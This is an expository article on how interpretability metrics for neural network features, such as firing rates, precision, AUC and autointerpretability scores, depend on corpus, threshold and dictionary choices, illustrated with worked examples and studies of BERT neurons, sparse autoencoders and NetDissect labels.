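# Why metrics for neural network features depend on how they are measured, and how to report them

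## What a feature metric measures

A feature metric is a number that describes how often an internal part of a neural network responds, what it responds to, or how much the network's output depends on it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings, compute these numbers for thousands or millions of features and use them to decide which features to study further and what to call them. Each number depends on how it was measured, and can change with the text, the cut-off or the tool.

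### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers at a given point in the stack are the model's activations there. If each list has 2,000 numbers, the activations for one token at one layer are a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions.

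Most language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has several components whose activations we can read. The attention output contains information gathered for each token from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, and "neurons" usually refers to its hidden units. Attention and the MLP both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum that passes to the next layer.

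A neuron is often a poor thing to measure, although it is the obvious choice because it is a single entry in the list. One neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

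A combination of neurons is a direction in activation space. To read a direction, one multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two concepts are each stored on their own neuron, and both are then rotated by 45 degrees. Concept A now produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and concept B produces (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons react to both concepts. But reading along A's direction still gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The rotation lost no information, and the concepts look mixed only when read along the neuron axes.

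The word "feature" can mean anything in a neural network that someone tries to interpret, such as a neuron, a direction or one of the latents described next.

### From activations to latents

A researcher who examines a trained network does not know which directions in its activation space matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large set of candidate directions from the activations alone. It encodes each activation as a list of mostly zeros, then reconstructs the activation from that list.

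The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes one number for each latent i:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned offset. The maximum sets every negative result to zero. Later variants of this basic design use other rules to decide which latents stay on.

The sparse code is the list of all these numbers, with far fewer nonzero entries than latents:

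z = (z₁, …, zₘ), where the count of nonzero zᵢ is much smaller than m

The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of directions dᵢ, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises the size of the code. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that without the penalty, the autoencoder could memorise its training data and separate nothing. The full set of learned directions is called the dictionary. Many papers call its entries "features", but "latents" is more exact, because it is an open question whether a latent corresponds to anything the network itself uses as a unit.

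Dictionaries range widely in size. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 latents, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction therefore left out up to about a third of the variance, which no metric computed on latents covers.

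Even a latent's activation depends on a choice of scale. If you halve a latent's encoder weights and offset and double its decoder vector, the reconstruction stays the same, but every activation of that latent is halved. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by multiplying each activation by the length of the latent's decoder vector. Without a step like this, "an activation above 5" means different things in different dictionaries.

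### Five kinds of metric

In a made-up example, latent 4217 seems to respond to medicine doses, as in "take 200 mg twice a day". A researcher runs the model over a million tokens of web text, and the latent's activation is above zero on 1,000 of them.

Its firing rate is the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds a threshold θ:

firing rate = (number of tokens with z > θ) / (number of tokens)

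With θ = 0 this gives 0.1%. Zero is a common choice; *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for sparse autoencoders, uses it to decide whether a latent fires. Templeton and colleagues call a latent "dead" if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead by this definition. But a latent that fires on each token independently with probability one in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not firing in such a sample, so some "dead" latents may fire too rarely for the sample to detect.

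To inspect top-activating examples, one runs the corpus through the model, sorts the text passages by the latent's activation, and reads the first k. This produces a number only if someone scores the passages. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. Latent 4217 fires on 1,000 tokens, so twenty would be 2% of its firings, and all twenty could be about medicine while many of the other 980 are not.

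If the corpus is labelled for a concept, we can treat the latent as a classifier and count its hits and misses. Suppose 1,500 of the million tokens are part of medicine doses, and the latent fires on 900 of those and on 100 others.

- Precision = firings on the concept / all firings = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90
- Recall = firings on the concept / all tokens of the concept = 900 / 1,500 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.72
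- AUC = probability that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, with ties counting half ≈ 0.80

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. AUC uses the order of the activations, so it needs no firing threshold, and chance would give 0.5. Here AUC is about 0.80 because 60% of the concept tokens have higher activations than almost every other token, while the remaining 40% tie with them at zero. The same latent on the same corpus therefore has a precision of 0.90, an AUC of 0.80, an F1 of 0.72 and a recall of 0.60, and reporting only that it "scored 0.9" gives the highest of the four.

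Labels are expensive, and for most latents nobody knows in advance which concept to label. An autointerpretability score gets round this with language models. One model reads examples on which the latent fires and writes an explanation, and a second model uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires in text that the first has not seen. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) scores the prediction one passage at a time, as the share of passages on which the second model is right about whether the latent fires anywhere:

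detection score = (number of correct yes/no predictions) / (number of passages)

This is one of several types of score, and they do not all reward the same thing.

None of these four kinds of metric touches the model's output. The causal effect of a latent does. One lets the model process a text, removes the latent's contribution zᵢdᵢ from the activations, lets the later layers run on what remains, and compares:

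effect = average over texts of [ y(model intact) − y(model with zᵢ = 0) ]

The quantity y might be the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Some researchers set zᵢ to its average value instead of zero, which can give a different effect.

### The setting belongs to the number

All of this fits one piece of notation. A metric is a function of the feature and of the conditions under which someone measured it:

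M(feature; corpus, threshold, sample size, layer and component, dictionary, scorer)

The arguments after the semicolon are the measurement setting. The "scorer" is the source of the judgement, which can be a set of human labels, a language model, or the output quantity y. Not every metric uses every argument. For example, a metric for a neuron doesn't use a dictionary, and AUC doesn't use a firing threshold, though it still requires someone to decide what counts as an example of the concept.

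A complete report of latent 4217's precision would give the value, 0.90, and the conditions of measurement: 1,000 firings in a million tokens of web text, a threshold of zero, the residual stream after layer 12, a named dictionary, and labels by two annotators. A second researcher would need these details to get the same result or to understand a different one.

Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests. Suppose a test catches 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a positive result is right about 95% of the time. If the same test is used in a screening programme where one person in a thousand is ill, a positive result is right less than 2% of the time.

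Shi and colleagues give an example in which two measurements of the same feature differ only because of the read-out. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability p, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. One way to recover the first feature is to use h when it is positive and zero otherwise. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the feature's variance, or 0.99 when p = 0.01. The best linear prediction from the same h explains exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. At p = 0.01, a researcher using a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) would report that the feature is half recoverable from h, a colleague using the other read-out would report that it is almost fully recoverable, and both would have measured correctly.

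*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places this principle before all its others: researchers should ask how much of an interpretation depends on how someone measured it. A good metric can still vary with the text it is measured on. If latent 4217 fires on 2% of the tokens in package leaflets and almost never in film reviews, the difference is a fact about the latent, and probably the most useful one available. A researcher should report both rates, because a single average would hide that difference.

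Scores also vary because of random noise in the evaluation, which averaging over more runs reduces. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard evaluations five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. The average autointerpretability score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. For one setting of a test that removes latents and checks which classifiers get worse, the average was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, more than a fifth of the average.

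Other choices are conventions, which have no correct value that more data or thought could reveal. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) plots three measures of how coherent a latent's meaning is, for every latent in one dictionary. The distributions are continuous and mostly have a single peak, with no gap between "semantic" latents and the rest. The paper therefore uses a percentile cut-off, which seems reasonable but fixes in advance the share of latents that pass, so that share is not a finding. The best anyone can do with a convention is to state it and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

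### Four claims of rising strength

People attach quite different statements to the same score. Latent 4217 can illustrate four of them.

"It scored 0.9 here" reports a measurement in a particular setting. It is true if someone counted correctly in that setting, and it doesn't imply anything about what the latent would do on other text.

The claim "It ranks first among these features" is a comparison, so every feature needs a score under the same setting, and the gap at the top has to be larger than the gap that a repeat run would produce by itself. The claim also depends on the metric. For example, a latent with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.95 would rank below latent 4217 on precision but above it on F1, by 0.81 to 0.72. Ranking first may also mean little if all the candidates are bad.

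To claim that a latent represents medicine doses, a researcher must show that this explains its firings better than the alternatives do. For example, the latent may simply respond to the string "mg". Most uses of "mg" in web text may well concern medicine, so the precision of 0.90 would fit either explanation. To tell them apart, the researcher needs text for which they predict different results, such as "two tablets at bedtime", which is a dose written without "mg", or "sodium 140 mg" on a food label, which isn't a medicine dose. The low recall of 0.60 already suggests that doses written without "mg" are worth checking.

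A latent with a high autointerpretability score can still fail to fire on new text resembling the text that already activates it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) compares autointerpretability scores with sensitivity, a measure of how reliably a latent fires on such text. Of 1,347 latents with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Most had a higher sensitivity, but a researcher studying a single latent cannot tell from its autointerpretability score which group it belongs to.

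The word "represents" is also confusing, because authors use it for claims of different strengths. Shi and colleagues use it for the lowest of their six levels of claim, that some read-out of the activations predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores them. Hu and colleagues use it in a similarly modest way, for information that someone could decode. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, require more than decodability. In their example, certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. They argue that this justifies saying that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Readers should therefore check which sense a paper uses. The stronger sense seems natural for a single latent, since a label such as "the medicine-dose latent" implies that this latent, and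 not merely the layer as a whole, tracks doses.

Testing the claim "the model uses it for medicine doses" requires an intervention, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what the network does. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. For latent 4217, the experiment removes its contribution and checks whether the model gets worse at continuing sentences about doses. It also checks sentences about football and tax law, because a latent whose removal makes the model worse on every topic is not specific to doses.

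If the output does not change in such an experiment, the model may still have been using the latent. Hu and colleagues point out that after researchers switch off attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss. If the output does change, the latent matters on the texts tested, but the experiment does not show what operation the latent performs. Joshi and colleagues note the same limit in the refusal example, where a successful intervention does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new attacks.

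In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues tested these last two claims separately: whether the concept is reliably present when a latent is active, which they call specificity, and whether changing the latent changes behaviour in a relevant way. Their "specificity" is close to precision as defined above. Other papers that report "high specificity" may have measured something different. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly classifies as negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses the word for whether a component matters to the target behaviour and not to control behaviours.

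The four claims require progressively stronger evidence, but proving a later one does not automatically prove an earlier one. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about their own six levels. For example, removing latent 4217 might well spoil the model's predictions about doses even if it is only an "mg" latent, since doses usually contain "mg". The latent's label would then be wrong despite the real causal effect.

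### Reliability and validity

A metric is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists separate methods for checking two similar properties. Repeating the analysis with other random seeds, model checkpoints or paraphrased inputs shows whether a result is stable. Even if it is, finding out whether a component plays its supposed causal role still requires removing the component, isolating it or swapping its values.

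Chanin's audit shows that a metric can be fairly repeatable without being valid. One of the audited metrics, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of a classifier's deliberately trained bias disappears when the latents most associated with that bias are deleted. At the metric's usual setting, its standard deviation was about 4% of the score. To test validity, Chanin used artificial data built from known features and constructed an "oracle", a dictionary whose latents match 4,096 of those features exactly. The oracle should score at or near the top on any valid measure of dictionary quality, but Shi and colleagues report that it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained dictionaries on this metric.

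The autointerpretability score varied far less across repeats, but Chanin could not test it the same way, because artificial features have no meaning in natural language for a written explanation to describe. The score's small standard deviation is evidence that a second run would give nearly the same number, but it is little evidence of whether the explanation is correct.

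## Choosing the corpus

A neuron can seem to have one clear meaning on one corpus and a different, equally clear meaning on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while studying what single neurons respond to in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The version they used turns a sentence into 768 numbers.

They ran 624,712 sentences through the model: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia itself, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's activations at a marker token that BERT places before the text. These activations form a vector of 768 numbers, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. A neuron here is one entry in that vector.

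The top sentences for neuron 221 of the same model differed across three datasets. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Someone who looked only at those questions would probably have called it a song-title neuron. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

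### The BERT experiment

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers put together sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators searched each set for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set was random.

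| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 5.1 |

Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals, but its counts are enough to calculate them. The standard 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Top-activating sets therefore contain patterns far more often than sets of random sentences do. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but they show no sign of one.

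Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A label based on one corpus would often have failed on another, and nothing in the first corpus would have shown this.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. Sorting a corpus along a direction picks out the sentences at the edge of its region, and those at the edge of the Quora region differ in content from those at the edge of the fiction region. Activation size does little to distinguish them, since the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time across all neurons and all pairs of corpora.

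Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, and local clustering is the proposed reason that patterns appear at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the same part of the edge tend to resemble each other whichever direction one sorts by. A test of this compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on average) than where they had not (0.010), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). This supports clustering as a cause, but because both overlaps are low on a scale from 0 to 1, it is weaker support for the paper's view that clustering is the main cause.

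The third cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per direction examined and another found 1.6, which suggests that some of the patterns depended partly on the annotator's judgment.

A few outlying sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%, so these sentences do not fully explain it.

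The paper then distinguishes three ways in which a model could encode a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

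Top-activating examples from one corpus look much the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the researchers used individual words as a stand-in for concepts. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they sorted a corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, so fewer than one in ten of the trends found in any one corpus held in all of them.

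That 1.9% is still evidence for global directions. Five groups in random order would pass in all four independent corpora only about once in 13 million tries, although they would pass in a single corpus 1.7% of the time. The tokens with the most such trends were mainly very common ones, like quotation marks, "can" and "is".

These results come from sentence representations in the last layer of one old model, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder latent also differs from a BERT neuron because it is zero on most tokens, so its top examples may not be just the extremes of a continuous distribution. For both reasons, 2.5 meanings per feature may not be typical. The recommendation to test an interpretation on several corpora does not depend on that number, and following it takes little effort.

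### How prevalence changes precision

Precision can change with the corpus even when the feature responds to the concept in exactly the same way everywhere, just as a positive result from the diagnostic test meant less in the screening programme than in the clinic. Suppose that a feature fires on 90% of the tokens where a concept is present (its hit rate, h, which is the same thing as recall) and on 1% of all other tokens (its false-alarm rate, f). Let π be the concept's prevalence, the share of tokens on which it is present. Then:

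firing rate = πh + (1 − π)f

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Here is the same feature on a million tokens from each of two corpora:

| | Concept on 10% of tokens | Concept on 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Firings on the concept | 90,000 | 900 |
| Firings elsewhere | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Firing rate | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.08 |
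| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A researcher using the first corpus would call this feature a good detector of the concept, while one using the second would see that 92% of its firings were on something else and would probably discard the label. At these rates, precision rises above 0.5 when the concept covers more than about 1.1% of tokens.

Prevalence differs this much between real datasets. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared Pascal and ADE20k, two sets of labelled images that researchers use to interpret vision models. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A feature that fired on 90% of dog images and 1% of the rest would have a precision of 0.92 on Pascal and 0.31 on ADE20k.

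The simplest remedy is to report h, f and π separately, so that readers can recompute precision for another prevalence. Another is to put every result on a common prevalence. To compare how easily a model learns different concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a version of average precision (precision averaged over all thresholds) in which every concept has the same base rate. At a common prevalence of 1%, the feature in the table has a precision of 0.48 on both corpora. This correction is exact only if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the same in both corpora.

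Averaging precision over corpora causes a related error. The plain average of 0.91 and 0.08 is about 0.50, but precision over the pooled two million tokens is 0.83 (90,900 of 109,890 firings are on the concept), because most of the firings come from the first corpus. When corpora are the same size, you can average their firing rates directly, but not their precision.

### Easy and hard negatives

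AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares an example that contains the concept to one that doesn't. If we count only whether the feature in the table fires, its AUC is 0.945 in both corpora. That makes AUC useful for comparisons, but a reader who saw only the 0.945 could not tell that nine in ten of the feature's firings in the second corpus are on examples without the concept.

AUC stays the same only if the activations within each class keep the same distribution, and a change of corpus usually changes that too. Most text without medicine doses is nothing like a dose. Some of it is a near miss, such as "sodium 140 mg" on a food label. If a share w of the negative examples are near misses, then:

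AUC = w × (AUC against near misses) + (1 − w) × (AUC against unrelated text)

If a dose feature has an AUC of 0.99 against unrelated text and 0.60 against near misses, its AUC is 0.986 on general web text where 1% of the negatives are near misses, and 0.795 on nutrition pages where half of them are. The positive examples matter too. A corpus in which most doses read "200 mg" is easier than one in which many read "two tablets at bedtime".

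So an AUC of 0.99 is hard to interpret unless readers know where the negatives came from. Random text takes the least work to collect and is usually the easiest to distinguish from the positives. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a detection score in which a language model has to tell a feature's ten top-activating passages from ten random ones. Few random passages will be near misses, and the even split fixes the prevalence at 50% however rare the concept is in the corpus. It seems best to report two AUCs, one against random text and one against deliberately collected near misses. Readers can then use the formula above to estimate the AUC for any mixture of the two.

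### Labels from two image datasets

With images, researchers often choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts that annotators have marked in a "probe dataset". The choice of dataset affects both which labels are available and how they score. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the combined effect on a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, which compares the image areas where a neuron is highly active with the areas where annotators marked each object. They did this once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal.

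Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels (69 in the appendix's count). Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Others kept nearly the same meaning, such as neuron 9, whose label changed from "plant" to "potted plant".

One explanation is that these neurons are polysemantic and respond to both objects. The researchers checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed NetDissect's cut-off for both labels. I'd treat that check with some caution, because NetDissect's score falls when a concept is rare. The score is the area shared by the neuron's activation and the labelled concept, divided by the area that either covers. For the made-up feature in the prevalence table, the same kind of overlap would be 0.83 in the first corpus and 0.08 in the second. A neuron that responds to horses could therefore miss the cut-off on a dataset with few horses.

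Directions changed even more than labels. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each dataset and took its weights as the concept's direction. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Many directions can separate a concept from the rest of a dataset, and the other contents of the pictures affect which one a classifier finds. For example, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

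Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, and their appendix describes a way to check the resemblance that takes little compute. They retrained only the classifier's last layer, using the probe images, to reproduce the original model's predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. It matched 89.3% for a different model, a bird classifier probed with images from its own dataset.

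The advice suits claims about what a model has learned better than claims about a particular use. For example, someone who wants to know what a feature does when doctors use the model needs text from doctors, even if such text was rare in training. The study tested each method on only one model, so the share of neurons that change labels could be quite different in other models.

### The corpus that trained the dictionary

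A measurement on a latent involves three corpora: the text the language model was trained on, the text the dictionary was trained on, and the text used to evaluate the latent. Papers often name only one of them, so readers have to guess the other two.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) varied the autoencoder's training corpus while keeping the model fixed. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used text from the Pile, a large general collection, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. Both autoencoders had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers put both corpora into the model's chat format so that formatting could not explain a difference. They then evaluated each autoencoder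 on both corpora.

| Dictionary learned from | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on the Pile | Active latents per token on chat text | Active latents per token on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 81% | 74% | 57 | 71 |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% | 75 | 63 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, and with fewer active latents. The result of a comparison on a single corpus would have depended on the corpus.

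The gap of six or seven points understates how much the two dictionaries differ on one concept, refusal. A chat model's "refusal direction" is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. When Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from each dictionary's latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to beat a single latent from the chat dictionary. The chat dictionary's most important latent for the task fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's most important latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and another of its top three fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

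The researchers' explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, and a dictionary with a limited number of latents benefits little from using one for a rare concept. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it directly, though Templeton and colleagues had already found that a concept's frequency in the training data was closely tied to whether a dictionary contained it. Another comparison supports the importance of the data. A dictionary trained on chat text with activations from the base model (the version before chat training) rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model's activations.

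The authors call these results preliminary. They used one small model and one type of autoencoder, and trained only one dictionary on each corpus, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. Even so, the experiment is a reason to be careful with negative results. If a researcher searches a Pile dictionary for a refusal latent and finds nothing above an AUC of 0.7, the model may still have a good refusal direction that the dictionary lacks.

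*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on dictionaries for special domains, states more generally that dictionaries trained on pretraining data often miss concepts needed for particular tasks. Its example is the Kissane result, so it should not count as a second measurement. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) provides separate evidence from GPT-2 small, using words with several meanings. At all three dictionary sizes, dictionaries trained on the same kind of text as the test had higher precision, while those trained on a broad web corpus had higher recall.

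Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work that appears to conflict with this, in which the dictionary's training data had little effect on autointerpretability scores. I think both findings can be true, because such scores cover only the latents that a dictionary has. A dictionary without a refusal latent loses no points for the omission, so its average can be as high as that of a dictionary with one.

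### Specialisation or noise

When a feature's metric differs between two corpora, the feature may really behave differently on them, or the measurement may be too noisy to trust. Recent studies contain examples of both.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder latents in Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether a question is answerable, and tested them on several datasets. The latents transferred inconsistently between datasets. Linear probes on the residual stream beat the latents on data like the probes' training data, but the probes' results also varied widely on other data, so dependence on the corpus is not limited to sparse autoencoders.

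Van der Ben and colleagues scored features on the Pile, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. They accept that a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on code may just be specialised. But the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than random lists would. They attribute this to noise, since both corpora are general web text.

That argument needs a baseline for how much the scores change when the corpus stays the same, and the same paper includes one. When the researchers drew new sets of examples from the Pile, the scores of individual features varied about as much as they did between corpora, on three of the four metrics for the smaller model. So most of the disagreement between the Pile and C4 might have appeared even if both samples had come from the Pile. The two corpora may also be less alike than they sound, because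 the Pile includes scientific papers and code, and C4 has much less of either.

Comparing corpora also changes which features get measured. Of 258 features in the smaller model that were active on the sample from the Pile, only 190 were active on the samples from all four corpora, and the comparison used those 190. Most of the specialised features are probably among the other 68, so a study restricted to shared features will tend to understate specialisation. Such a study should report how many features it dropped and on which corpus each was inactive. Each sample had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so some of the dropped features may be rare rather than specialised.

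A researcher can handle most of these problems by choosing the corpora in a fixed order. The first step is to identify the population that the claim is about. "Latent 4217 detects medicine doses in patient leaflets" and "latent 4217 detects medicine doses in English" need different samples, and "latent 4217 detects medicine doses" doesn't specify a population. The main corpus should be a random sample from that population, including the dull parts. If the population is a mixture, say 80% web pages and 20% code, the sample should keep those proportions or the analysis should weight the results to match them.

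The next step is to split the main corpus in two at random, keeping each document whole. Passages from the same leaflet resemble each other, so dividing them between the halves would make the halves too similar. The difference between the halves is the baseline for noise.

The next step is to add one similar corpus and one distant one. For patient leaflets, these could be leaflets from another country's regulator and a collection of film reviews. Intuition about similarity can be wrong, so it makes sense to train a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. If it succeeds easily, the "similar" corpus isn't very similar in how the model represents it. A distant corpus can also keep the same meaning in a different form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), for example, compares labels across languages, scripts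 and rewordings.

If the two halves of the main corpus disagree, the result is noise, and more data is needed before interpreting the other corpora. If the halves agree but the similar corpus differs, the likely cause is something about the sampling, such as duplicated documents, different formatting or a different mix of topics. The metric should not be used to support a general claim until that cause is identified. If the halves and the similar corpus agree and only the distant corpus differs, the feature may well be specialised. Agreement across all the corpora supports a broader claim, but only about the range of text they cover.

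A feature may fire more often in one corpus than another only because the concept it responds to is more common there, which is worth checking before calling the feature specialised. Latent 4217 has a firing rate of 2% in leaflets. Suppose its rate in film reviews is 0.001%. If it fires on 60% of the doses in both corpora, it responds to doses in the same way in each, and its rate is lower in reviews because they mention so few. The label "medicine doses" can stay. If it fires on 60% of the doses in leaflets but 5% of those in reviews, the label is too broad, and "doses in leaflet-style text" would be closer. A random sample of film reviews will contain hardly any doses, so the researcher will have to search for reviews that mention one to tell these cases apart. The random sample is useful only for estimating how common doses are.

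## Setting the thresholds

Activations are graded, and so are most of the scores that researchers compute from them, but the conclusions usually come as a yes or a no: the latent fired, the label fits, the neuron is interpretable. Each of these needs a threshold, and one published figure can depend on several:

- The firing cut is the activation above which a feature counts as firing.
- The number of top examples fixes how far down the ranking someone reads.
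- The match cut is the overlap between a feature's firings and a labelled concept at which the concept becomes the feature's label.
- The interpretability cut is the score above which a feature joins the count of "interpretable" features.
- The dead cut is the number of firings below which researchers leave a feature out.

The threshold for counting a latent as dead is easy to miss because it changes only the denominator of the percentage reported. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 4,000 never fired in the sample and 2,400 passed an interpretability threshold. Then the interpretable share is 24% of all latents, or 40% of those that fired. The number of latents deleted in a removal test is also a threshold, and some benchmark scores reverse when it changes.

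### One feature at three cuts

Take a made-up text of 1,000 tokens, 50 of which carry some concept, and one feature measured at three firing cuts.

| Counts as firing | Firings | Firings on the concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0 | 200 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Activation above 2 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Activation above 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

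Each row leads to different descriptions of the same feature on the same text, all of them true. From the first row, someone could report that the feature catches 90% of the concept's occurrences, or that more than three quarters of its firings have nothing to do with the concept. From the second, they could report that it is a good detector, with an F1 of 0.73. From the third, they could report that it has perfect precision, or that it misses four in five of the concept's occurrences.

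Changing the threshold can also change how features rank. A second feature with an F1 of 0.60 at all three thresholds would beat this one at 0 and 5 but lose to it at 2. A paper that ranks features by F1 at one threshold, without explaining the choice, therefore does not establish which of the two is better.

### Network Dissection

The best-known thresholds in this field come from work on image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced NetDissect, the method that produced the "pool table" and "horse" labels in the previous section. NetDissect uses two thresholds, 0.005 and 0.04, and later researchers have reused both.

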